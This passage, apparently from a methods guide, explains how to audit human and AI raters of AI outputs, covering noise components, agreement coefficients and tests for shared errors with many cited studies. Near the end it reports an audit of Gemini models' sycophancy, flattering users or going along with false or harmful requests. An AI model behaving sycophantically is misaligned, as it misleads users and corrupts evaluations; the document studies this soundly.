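remainders' mean square = 10 / ((3 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 2.5

The divisors are smaller than before because deviations from a sample's own average understate the variation in the pool. The remainders' mean square directly estimates the pattern and occasion variance. The raters' mean square contains that same variance plus three times the level variance, so

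level variance = (3 − 2.5) / 3 = 0.167

pattern and occasion variance = 2.5

Level noise now makes up 6% of the system noise squared, down from 37.5%. (If the raters' mean square had been below 2.5, the level variance would have come out negative, and analysts usually report zero in that case.)

This audit is too small to give very reliable percentages or to show which kind of noise is larger. If the scores follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for the level variance runs from zero to about 15 times the pattern and occasion variance. Changing a single rating can also reverse the result. If C had given output 2 a 4 instead of a 6, the estimates would have been 1.5 for level variance and 0.94 for pattern and occasion variance.

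An audit needs many raters to estimate level noise well. Even with unlimited outputs, the standard error of the estimated level variance is roughly √(2/(k − 1)) times the true variance, where k is the number of raters. That is 100% for three raters, 50% for nine and 25% for 33.

Repeat scores can be used to split the 2.5 into occasion noise and stable pattern noise. Occasion variance is half the average squared difference between a rater's first and second scores for the same output, because both scores contain occasion noise. Suppose A, B and C score the three answers again two weeks later, and the nine changes are 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, −1, 0 and −1. Their squares average 1, so the occasion variance is 0.5, which leaves about 2.0 for stable pattern noise.

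### An audit of commonsense questions

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applied the framework from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book to the human labels used in two AI tests. The raters judged everyday statements written for the tests, not AI outputs, but errors in their labels still affect an AI system's score.

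In the first audit, three PhD students and three researchers on the study judged 2,379 prompts about a vacation abroad, a camping trip, bad weather and a visit to the dental hygienist. Nearly every question came in two formats. In one, raters scored possible answers from 1 (bad fit) to 4 (very good fit), such as "an hour" or "nine days" for the time it takes to set up a small tent. In the other, they marked statements such as "It takes 1 h to set up a small tent" true or false. The researchers then converted scores of 1 and 2 to 0 and scores of 3 and 4 to 1, so that both formats had the same scale.

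In each pair of figures in the table, the first uses the paper's original definition and the second uses its modified one. The last column is a recalculation explained below.

| Format and topic | Level noise | Pattern noise | System noise | Residual (a variance) | Recalculated system noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-point, vacation | 0.035 | 0.380 / 0.224 | 0.457 / 0.338 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
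| Four-point, camping | 0.064 | 0.403 / 0.225 | 0.475 / 0.337 | 0.059 | 0.25 |
| Four-point, weather | 0.162 | 0.399 / 0.234 | 0.482 / 0.358 | 0.047 | 0.27 |
| Four-point, dental | 0.066 | 0.401 / 0.230 | 0.488 / 0.361 | 0.073 | 0.28 |
| True/false, vacation | 0.046 | 0.401 / 0.229 | 0.476 / 0.343 | 0.063 | 0.26 |
| True/false, camping | 0.021 | 0.397 / 0.222 | 0.467 / 0.332 | 0.061 | 0.25 |
| True/false, weather | 0.051 | 0.414 / 0.223 | 0.484 / 0.336 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
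| True/false, dental | 0.024 | 0.410 / 0.228 | 0.487 / 0.349 | 0.069 | 0.26 |

Kejriwal and colleagues conclude that pattern noise is much larger than level noise. This seems right, but neither of their definitions of pattern noise measures it properly.

The original definition of "pattern noise" is the standard deviation of the prompts' average labels. If all six raters agree that 60 of 100 statements are true and 40 are false, this measure is 0.49, because it counts real differences between true and false statements. The paper points out this problem. Its modified definition takes the standard deviation of the labels for each prompt, and then the standard deviation of those standard deviations. The result is correctly zero when everyone agrees, but it is also zero when the raters split three to three on every prompt, because every prompt then has the same standard deviation, 0.5. The paper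 acknowledges that uniform disagreement gives a low value, and defends this by saying that the measure is meant to capture how disagreement differs between prompts.

In the small worked example, pattern noise is √1.111, or 1.05 points, whereas the original definition gives 0.82 and the modified one 0.35. The paper's residual for the same table would be exactly 1.111, so the residual contains the pattern noise, with occasion noise mixed in.

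The residual is a variance and level noise is a standard deviation, so they can't be compared directly, as the paper does when it describes them as about the same size. On the vacation prompts in the four-point format, a residual of 0.063 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.25, about seven times the level noise. The recalculated column adds the squared level noise to the residual and takes the square root. This gives system noise between 0.25 and 0.28 in all eight datasets, which means two raters gave different labels to about 15% to 19% of prompts. Level noise made up 1% to 6% of squared system noise in seven datasets and 36% in the eighth, the weather prompts in the four-point format.

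The true/false format reduced level noise in three of the four topics, most of all for weather, where it fell from 0.162 to 0.051. Level noise rose slightly for the vacation prompts. The paper attributes the reduction to a simpler scale being easier to understand. Another possibility is that 2 on the four-point scale meant "not sure" and the researchers counted it as 0, so a cautious rater looked like a harsh one. The residual did not fall similarly, so the simpler format apparently did little to settle disagreements about particular prompts.

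### Crowd workers and ChatGPT's score

In the second audit, 244 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled 2,000 sentences, such as "He drinks milk", as plausible or implausible. Each sentence received five labels, for a total of 10,000. The average worker labelled 41 sentences and the busiest 258, so this wasn't a crossed design.

Kejriwal and colleagues found amounts of noise similar to those in the first audit. As they raised the minimum number of sentences a worker had to have labelled to be included, level noise declined in steps and eventually fell below 0.05, while pattern and system noise hardly changed. Leaving out the busiest workers made no difference.

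The apparent decline in level noise among workers who label more sentences may show only that larger batches of sentences resemble one another more closely, not that these workers have more uniform standards. About half the sentences are implausible. Even if every worker were perfectly accurate, their averages over ten random sentences would differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.5/√10 = 0.16, because some would happen to get more plausible sentences than others. With 100 sentences each, this would fall to 0.05. Giving all the workers the same sentences would have avoided this problem.

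The researchers then tested ChatGPT on 100 sentences from each of three groups, sorted by how the workers' votes had split. They compared its answers with the workers' majority vote and the test's published labels.

| Workers' votes | Sentences in the group | ChatGPT's accuracy against the majority | Against the published labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1,249 | 95% | 95% |
| 4 to 1 | 497 | 90% | 86% |
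| 3 to 2 | 254 | 70% | 76% |

The low score on the most disputed sentences doesn't necessarily mean that ChatGPT reasoned badly about them. Another five workers might easily reverse a three-to-two majority, and some sentences have no obvious answer, such as "a dog plays volleyball", which some workers found plausible. Changing the reference moved ChatGPT's score by four points in one group and six in another, but in opposite directions. Weighted by group size, its overall accuracy is between 90% and 91% with either reference.

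### Audits of AI outputs

HealthBench allows a much larger audit, and its raters judged AI outputs. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an AI's answer met a particular criterion. Usually two physicians judged each of the 29,511 pairs of answer and criterion, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs. Differences in the physicians' general severity explained only 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

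The paper attributes the remaining 81.8% to pattern and occasion noise. That figure is too high because the model has no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. The disagreement rate allows a rough correction, since the noise variance for yes-or-no verdicts is half the rate at which pairs of raters disagree. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, so system noise had a variance of about 0.11, or about 61% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% for severity leaves about 58% for pattern and occasion noise, which is still far more than level noise.

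Some of this disagreement looks avoidable. When a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, the odds that physicians would disagree were about two and a half times as high as in cases with no recognised uncertainty. Real medical ambiguity had no measurable effect on those odds. But missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement.

Level noise can be much larger when raters have less guidance. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked three fluent Bangla speakers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well emojis chosen by eight AI models captured the emotion in 290 sentences. Each speaker rated every model's choice for every sentence, giving 6,960 ratings. The raters' averages were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and level noise made up about a third of the system noise squared. Average differences between the models accounted for only 0.7% of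 the total variation.

Part of the pattern noise came from how the raters reacted to length. Each additional emoji raised one rater's score by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and made no clear difference to the third's. The raters therefore favoured different models, and the top-ranked model changed if either of two particular raters dropped out. The study had only three raters, so it gives only a rough idea of level noise, and it had no repeats, so it gives no separate figure for occasion noise.

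### Asking the same rater twice

Studies that have people judge the same AI outputs more than once find that they often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

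| First judgment | Same answer preferred three days later | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Suppose a rater consistently prefers one answer in each pair but picks the other one time in five. Ignoring the option to call the answers equal, the rater's choices in two sessions would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, which is close to the overall result.

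Because slight preferences were so unstable, the researchers used only strong ones to train and test their reward model. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the evidence is thin. There were so few comparisons that a gap of 15 percentage points could easily be chance, and they all came from ten people.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found steadier judgments over a much shorter delay. Eight raters scored how similar pairs of AI responses were, on a five-point scale. Each saw three pairs again at least 12 items later, with the responses in reverse order. Of the 24 repeated ratings, 16 were identical for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and the rest differed by one point. The square root of half the average squared change gives an occasion noise of about 0.41, 0.35 and 0.32 points respectively.

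The same raters agreed with one another least on the meaning scale, even though each rater was most consistent on that scale when rating the same item again. This suggests that most of the noise in the meaning ratings came from stable differences between raters. But the raters saw the repeated items in the same sitting and may have remembered some of their answers, so these figures probably understate occasion noise.

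### What agreement coefficients measure

Most studies of AI outputs report an agreement coefficient instead of noise components. Different coefficients can give very different impressions of the same ratings.

Percent agreement is the share of judgments on which raters match. Suppose two raters check 100 answers. They both call 90 safe and two unsafe. They disagree on the other eight, and each rater calls four of those unsafe. Their agreement is 92%. But each of them calls 94% of answers safe, so they would agree often even if they assigned their labels at random at that rate.

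Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently, and its estimate becomes small when one label dominates. Here that estimate is 0.113, so AC1 is 0.91 for the same 100 pairs of judgments that gave a raw agreement of 92% and a kappa of 0.29.

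Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement we would expect if the scores were shuffled among the outputs. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count scores of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than scores of 4 and 5. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

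The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance that comes from differences between outputs. *How Far Are We?* (2026) gives the formula for a common version, known as ICC(2,1), with n outputs and k raters. MS stands for mean square:

ICC(2,1) = (MS outputs − MS remainders) / (MS outputs + (k − 1) × MS remainders + (k/n) × (MS raters − MS remainders))

In the three-by-three example, the mean square is 3 for outputs, 3 for raters and 2.5 for the remainders. The ICC is therefore 0.5/8.5, or about 0.06, which means that only about 6% of the variance in a single rating comes from the output.

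An ordinary correlation ignores level noise. If one rater gives three answers 7, 8 and 9 and another gives them 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, but ICC(2,1) is only 0.18. The simpler one-way ICC, which doesn't separate raters' severity from other noise, would be negative here. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) makes the same point about its own results, that an ICC of zero can reflect raters' different baselines. Sadab and Sakhawat ran into this problem with their emoji ratings when they first described correlations of 0.17 to 0.18 as low but positive agreement, then found an alpha of only 0.014.

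The ICC also depends on how much the outputs differ. In the small example, the estimated system noise squared is 2.667 and the variance between outputs is 0.167. If the variance between outputs had been 24, the ICC would have been 0.9 with the same noise. An audit should therefore report noise in points on the rating scale as well as a coefficient.

### Published agreement rates

In 2023, Bansal and colleagues had four people choose between answers from Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot model. One person's choice matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when either the person or the majority, but not both, called the answers equal. Earlier work had reported rates around 60%.

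More recent studies vary widely. For *RAVEL* (2026), writing experts scored AI-written texts. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026) had people check AI responses for historical revisionism, and *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI responses with those of automated judges.

| Source | What people judged | Raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Whether AI health answers met a criterion | 186 physicians, usually two per case | Unanimous on 77.5% of cases |
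| *RAVEL* | AI-written texts | 36 experts, two per text | Kappa 0.71 |
| *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* | 30 AI responses | 5 | AC1 0.56 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Similarity of 90 pairs of AI responses | 8, three per pair | Alpha 0.61 for form, 0.37 overall, 0.33 for meaning |
| Sadab and Sakhawat | Emojis chosen by AI models | 3 | Alpha 0.014 |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | 300 AI responses | 9 | Average correlation 0.967 |

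The tasks and coefficients are too different for these figures to show whether agreement has improved since 2023. The last row also has an ICC of 0.996, but that is for the average of all nine raters, which is always more reliable than one person's rating. The correlation of 0.967 between individuals is still very high. It could result from clear instructions, a sample of very good and very bad responses, or raters influencing one another.

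### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

None of these coefficients uses a reference judgment. If the two safety raters had both overlooked a dangerous error in ten of the 90 answers they called safe, their percent agreement, kappa, AC1 and alpha would be the same.

A shared error can even make agreement look better. Suppose raters A, B and C all dislike short answers, and each takes three points off output 2 for being short. Its scores fall from 4, 5 and 6 to 1, 2 and 3. The raters differ from one another by as much as before, so the noise hasn't changed. But ICC(2,1) rises from 0.06 to 0.70, because the formula counts the three-point error as a real difference in quality between outputs.

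Agreement between a rater's own repeated judgments has the same weakness. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and an AI model each scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and the model's first and second scores agreed more closely than the people's did. The paper warns that a model can be this consistent while repeating the same bias.

*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) compared ratings of the same classroom teaching by models and human experts. Some models looked better than the experts by standard metrics, but methods that allow for errors in the human labels revealed spurious correlations and racial biases in both sets of ratings.

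## Testing for errors the raters share

To find a shared error, a developer needs information that doesn't come from the raters. The developer can get it from reference judgments, by giving the panel outputs with known answers or good outputs with planted faults. The developer can also run an experiment, changing something that shouldn't affect the rating, such as an answer's length or tone, and checking whether the ratings change.

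### Known answers

In a known-answer test, the developer adds outputs that already have reference judgments to the raters' normal queue, without telling the raters which ones are tests. The developer then estimates the raters' shared error on each test output by averaging their ratings and subtracting the reference judgment.

In the small worked example, raters A, B and C gave three chatbot answers average scores of 6, 5 and 7, and their system noise squared was 1.778. The table shows how wrong they would be under three sets of true scores if these three raters were the whole pool.

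| True scores | Shared errors | Average bias | Variance of the shared errors | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 6 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 + 1.778 = 2.778 |
| 7, 3, 5 | −1, +2, +2 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 2 + 1.778 = 4.778 |
| 8, 2, 8 | −2, +3, −1 | 0 | 4.667 | 0 + 4.667 + 1.778 = 6.444 |

The last column uses the error equation, with its bias term split in two because there are now several outputs:

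mean squared error = (average bias)² + variance of the shared errors + system noise²

The variance in the middle measures the output-specific shared error. With true scores of 7, 3 and 5, the shared errors are −1, +2 and +2, which average 1. They differ from that average by −2, +1 and +1, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2.

The raters' scores are the same in every row, so no agreement coefficient would change. If the true scores are 5, 4 and 6, the developer can remove the whole shared error by subtracting one point from every rating. If they are 7, 3 and 5, the same correction leaves a mean squared shared error of 2. If they are 8, 2 and 8, the average bias is zero, so there is nothing to subtract, yet shared errors make up 72% of the mean squared error. A near-zero average bias is therefore poor evidence that a panel is accurate. It's safer to also report the typical size of the shared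 errors, which in the last case is √4.667, or about 2.2 points.

Three real raters would be a sample, so part of the gap between their average and the truth would be noise that averaging had not removed. The audit estimated the noise variance of a single rater from the wider pool as 2.667, so an average of three has a variance of 2.667/3 = 0.889. The developer should subtract this from the mean square of the panel's errors. If the true scores are 5, 4 and 6, the mean square is 1 and 0.111 is left, so the one-point error could easily be noise. If the true scores are 8, 2 and 8, the mean square is 4.667 and 3.778 is left.

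The test works only on outputs whose correct rating somebody can establish, and these may be easier to rate than the rest. A panel that does well on textbook arithmetic could still share serious errors about legal advice. Evaluators can get around this by drawing test outputs at random from normal work and paying specialists to establish the correct ratings, but this costs more and makes the result depend on the specialists.

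### Planted faults

Serious faults may be too rare in normal work to test raters on. A developer can instead plant faults in correct outputs and count how many the raters catch. The developer also needs to show the unaltered originals to other raters, because a rater who rejects everything will catch every planted fault.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) shows why a test of reviewers needs correct items as well as faulty ones. Twelve AI models reviewed hardware-design code modules one at a time. The modules came in pairs written to the same specification, one faulty and one correct. GPT-4.1 missed 1.8% of the faulty modules and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 3.5%, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 58.8% of the correct modules, compared with Claude's 1.8%. A test with only faulty modules would have ranked GPT-4.1 higher, even though it was the worse reviewer.

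Mahmud also had three models each judge every module five times and took each model's majority verdict. Accuracy didn't improve, because each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of modules, so the majority usually repeated the model's mistakes.

A panel that catches planted faults may still miss natural ones. On 42 designs for which Mahmud had both kinds, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). The planted bugs changed a single operator, such as a comparison sign. The real bugs came from AI-written code, and Mahmud suggests they were harder to see because the model had generated the surrounding code to look right.

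The gap was much wider in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), which tested automated checks on an AI system that answers questions by querying a database. The checks blocked every planted error of four kinds and 70–90% of errors of the other four kinds, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the system had actually produced. They also blocked at least a third of the unaltered correct answers, so even the planted-error figures overstate how well the checks separate wrong answers from right ones.

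Planted faults can also be too hard. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and asked them to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least one time in three. People found these bugs harder to spot than the natural ones. But a rater had already caught every natural bug, so the comparison leaves out bugs that all raters overlook, which are the ones a test for shared errors is meant to find.

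Another part of the study comes closer to testing for those faults. An AI critic reviewed ChatGPT answers that a rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, people looked at the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When a second rater judged "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating.

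The percentages have different bases, so they don't show that an unaided second opinion misses three-quarters of the errors. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged. If the critic flagged a quarter of all the answers, its confirmed problems would amount to 6% of the total, the same as the second rater's. Some people may also have seen a fault only because the critique described one, since McAleese and colleagues found that their critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist.

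A developer should plant several kinds of fault, because a panel may miss one kind and catch the rest. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI reviewing systems. Together the systems caught 93. For all seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found the same weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. When a note contained added or altered content, eight versions of a judge ranked it below the correct version 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. For omissions, the rate was 50–63%, where guessing would give 50%.

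People may have different blind spots, but a bigger panel might still not catch more errors. The paper cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or factual mistakes. If each physician had a one-in-three chance of noticing each error, a large panel voting by majority would miss nearly all of them.

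How hard a fault is to find also depends on who is looking. For *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted errors. All three readers noticed an ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed a security hole. Three people are too few to establish a detection rate, but a small pretest like this can help a developer spot faults that are too obvious or that the pool of raters lacks the knowledge to find.

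Planting many faults may change how raters work. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer looked up more figures when the researchers told it that errors were more common. People may not react the same way, but raters who kept finding faults could plausibly become more careful. Keeping the fault rate near normal avoids this problem but leaves few faults to test with. If 2% of outputs are normally faulty, a test of 1,000 outputs contains only about 20 faults.

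Finally, the reference can be wrong. Mahmud began with 120 pairs of modules and found that in six of them the "faulty" module worked correctly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs had produced half the apparent misses. When nearly every rater contradicts the reference on an output, the developer should check the reference before concluding that the raters share an error.

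### Changing a feature that shouldn't matter

A randomised-feature test doesn't need a reference judgment. The developer prepares two versions of an output that deserve the same rating, and chance decides which version each rater sees. With enough raters, the average rating of each version is the true score plus that version's shared error:

average for version 1 = T + b₁

average for version 2 = T + b₂

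difference = b₁ − b₂

T cancels, so the difference measures how much the feature changes the shared error. Without random assignment, the raters who saw the long version might simply be more lenient.

Suppose 200 raters check an answer that wrongly says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin. Half see the claim stated confidently, and half see it stated tentatively. If 70 of the 100 raters who see the confident version call it correct, and 50 of the 100 who see the tentative version do, the confident tone has raised the share of wrong verdicts by about 20 percentage points, with a standard error of about seven points.

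Half the raters accept the dangerous claim even when it sounds tentative, but the experiment can't detect this error because it affects both versions and cancels in the subtraction. If the claim had been true, the same figures would have meant that the tentative tone made raters reject a correct answer. A pharmacist has to determine whether the claim is true, so it makes sense to run the test on outputs with known answers where possible.

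For preference labels, the easiest feature to vary is the order of the two answers. If raters prefer answer A 70% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, the order shifts their preference by ten percentage points. Order strongly affects some AI judges. When Mahmud showed the models both modules together and then swapped their order, Llama 3.3 70B changed its choice on 20 of 114 pairs.

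Developers can test only the features they think to vary. A developer who varies length and order won't discover that raters trust any answer containing a citation. An average difference of zero can also hide strong effects. Some raters may prefer long answers while others prefer short ones, or all raters may reward length in medical answers and punish it in jokes. The developer has to break the results down by rater to detect the first pattern and by type of output to detect the second.

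Changing one feature without changing anything else is harder. A longer answer usually contains more information, so it may deserve its higher rating. Tone can carry information too, since "this may help" is more accurate than "this will help" if the evidence is weak. Before the test, people who won't take part in it should check that both versions of an answer make the same claims and deserve the same rating.

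### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) faced this difficulty in an early study of tone, *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They asked five language models to summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They used hidden instructions to make the models respond cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. They used other instructions to request simple or complex language. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each response and were advised to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers checked 300 of the responses themselves to estimate the true error rates.

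| Tone | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of responses | 12.5% | about 5 points |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | about 16 points |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | about 22 points |

The crowdworkers ranked the three tones by number of errors in the reverse of the correct order, finding the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. Complex language made no clear difference to how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

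An agreement coefficient would have done little to reveal the raters' shared mistakes, because raters who overlook most factual errors will agree that most responses have none. In an earlier part of the study, the crowdworkers' AC1 for factual errors was 0.64, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

The models wrote a new response for each tone, so this wasn't a clean randomised-feature test. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The comparison with the researchers' own marks partly deals with this, since it measures how far the crowdworkers were off for each tone. But the researchers weren't independent judges of their own hypothesis, and their 300 responses covered five styles. If each style had 60 responses, the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% is about seven responses. The evidence that crowdworkers missed many errors is therefore stronger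 than the evidence on how much tone mattered.

A factorial design can separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) combined three levels of confidence with two levels of detail and showed every participant responses of all six kinds. This lets researchers measure the effect of confidence among responses with the same amount of detail. The experiment was about participants' own beliefs, not their ratings of the answers, but the same design would work for a rater panel.

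Newer evidence on length and layout comes from ordinary ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared people's ratings of AI responses after accounting for the prompt, the model and the position of the response. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more rating points, and a similar increase in lists and headings with 1.93 more. Relevance to the prompt, as estimated from the text, was associated with 3.69 more.

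Length was therefore more strongly associated with ratings than relevance was. This fits the older finding by Hosking and colleagues that raters preferred longer responses until they became repetitive. But neither study randomised length, and raters may have scored longer responses higher because they covered more of what the user asked. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5.56 points comes from bias towards length and how much from real quality added by the extra words.

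### Passing a summary that contains an error

Raters can also share an error by applying the wrong rule. Many tests of AI-written summaries count a summary as faithful only if the source document supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected that people instead pass a summary when most of it is supported. If two of three sentences are supported, the strict rule gives the summary 0, the lowest sentence score, while the average is 0.67.

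The datasets they used had one label per summary, not per sentence, so they had five AI judges label every sentence as faithful or not. They then calculated the lowest and average scores for each summary and checked which correlated more strongly with the dataset's label. With perfect judges and labels that follow the strict rule, the lowest score would have a correlation of exactly 1. The average would have a slightly lower correlation, about 0.95 for three-sentence summaries in which each sentence has a 90% chance of being supported.

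| Dataset | Correlation with the strict rule | Correlation with the average | Judges for which the average was higher | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.20 to 0.39 | 0.21 to 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.07 to 0.19 | 0.17 to 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.15 to 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.14 to 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 24 of 27 |

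The last column comes from a manual review. Zhang and colleagues took the sentences that all five judges had flagged in summaries labeled "faithful" and compared them with the source. Some confirmed errors were substantial, such as a summary that put Barcelona six points clear when, according to the source, the manager was six games from the title. Others were scraps of web page text like "click here for all the latest Manchester United news", which a sensible rater might ignore.

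HaluEval has by far the most summaries, 20,000, and the clearest difference between the correlations, but its summary labels come from how the dataset was built, not from human judgments. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, treated existing summaries of news articles as correct, had ChatGPT write plausible false versions, and used ChatGPT again to select the most convincing. People labelled only a separate set of 5,000 responses to general questions. Zhang and colleagues describe this construction in an appendix, though they count the dataset among those with human labels. The 24 confirmed errors show that some of the supposedly correct summaries were faulty, but they aren't evidence about raters.

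Without HaluEval, the review confirmed 37 of 51 flagged sentences, or 73%. That is good evidence that some "faithful" labels are wrong, but it isn't an error rate for the labels, because the review covered only summaries that the judges had flagged. Flagged summaries made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN and 40% in AggreFact-Other, but many of the "sentences" in AggreFact-Other are fragments that nobody could check. The reviewers were also the paper's authors, and they knew that the judges had flagged every sentence they had to label.

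The correlations depend on how well the AI judges stand in for people who check each sentence. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a correct ten-sentence summary, the lowest score drops from 1 to 0, but the average drops only to 0.9. Unreliable judges can therefore make the average correlate better than the lowest score with raters' judgments, even when raters follow the strict rule.

Zhang and colleagues calculated the error rate needed to produce this effect. It was 17.5% of sentences for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, while for DiverSumm no error rate below 50% would be enough. On a hand-checked sample, all the judges' estimated error rates were below these thresholds. The paper says that the confidence intervals were too, but every interval it reports for AggreFact-CNN extends past 17.5%, with upper ends between 22% and 26%. The calculation also assumes that judges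 make both kinds of mistake equally often, although the judges were instructed to call a sentence unfaithful when in doubt.

Even perfect judges couldn't show that raters average. Suppose a rater of the same three-sentence summaries fails every summary in which they notice an error, but overlooks 70% of the unsupported sentences. Their labels would have a correlation of 0.52 with the average and 0.51 with the strict rule. The correlation with the average is slightly higher, even though the rater isn't averaging, because they are more likely to pass a summary with one error than a summary with three.

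Overlooked errors are a likely explanation in some cases because of how the datasets were labeled. For CLIFF, which supplies 300 of the 1,017 summaries in AggreFact-CNN, raters marked individual words as wrong, and a formula later failed any summary with a mark, so a faulty summary could pass only if nobody had marked the fault. SummEval, which supplies another 399, is a better place to look for the effects of averaging because its raters scored whole summaries from 1 to 5.

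Zhang and colleagues also ran the analysis on two datasets in which people had labelled single sentences. An AI model split each sentence into separate claims, and the AI judges checked every claim. The average had the higher correlation in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. But when the researchers reviewed 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed the flag in only nine, so the judges' own mistakes could account for much of the difference.

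In a more direct test, the developer would put the same false sentence into summaries with two, five or ten true sentences and assign the summaries to raters at random. Raters who follow the strict rule and read carefully should fail all the summaries equally often. If longer summaries pass more often, the raters may be averaging across sentences, or they may be missing the error among more text. To help distinguish these explanations, the developer could ask another group to mark each sentence separately. If that group catches the false sentence every time, the first group was probably averaging rather than missing the error.

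### Letting one quality colour another

Developers often ask raters to score several qualities separately to learn what is wrong with an output. This works only if raters can judge each quality on its own. Psychologists call it a halo effect when a rater's general impression affects every score.

Hosking and colleagues found a shared error using a variation on the randomised-feature test. They sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch does not make the response's facts any less true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters nevertheless reported more factual errors and more self-contradictions in the mismatched responses. Inattention is an unlikely cause, since raters gave the mismatched response the lower rating in over 97% of pairs.

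*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) reports a possibly larger case from an audit of Google's Gemini models. The audit used prompts that invited the models to flatter users or go along with something false or harmful. One score measured how sycophantic a response was, meaning how far it went to please the user, and another measured how fully it complied instead of refusing. A response can be sycophantic without complying, for example by refusing a request while praising the person who made it. Five people scored 73 of the responses. The correlation between the two scores was 0.71 for these raters and 0.07 for the AI judge on the same responses.

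The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. Keough chose the 73 responses because the AI judge's repeated votes on them disagreed, so they weren't typical. The judge's correlation was 0.36 across all 8,830 responses, and three other AI judges had correlations of 0.23 to 0.41 on a broader sample of 1,200.

The human panel is also weak evidence about people in general. Keough was one of the five raters, three others were family members, and the panel knew too much about the study's hypotheses to count as independent. The raters agreed poorly on how sycophantic a response was, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.21. Keough treats the panel as a consistency check and leaves open whether untrained raters should separate the two qualities at all.

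If the responses that complied really were more flattering, a high correlation would be accurate and the AI judge's 0.07 would be the error. To find out, a developer could write four replies to each prompt and show each rater one at random: a refusal with praise, a plain refusal, compliance with praise or plain compliance. If plain compliance got higher sycophancy scores than a plain refusal, even on harmless requests where complying isn't flattery, the raters would be letting compliance affect their sycophancy scores.

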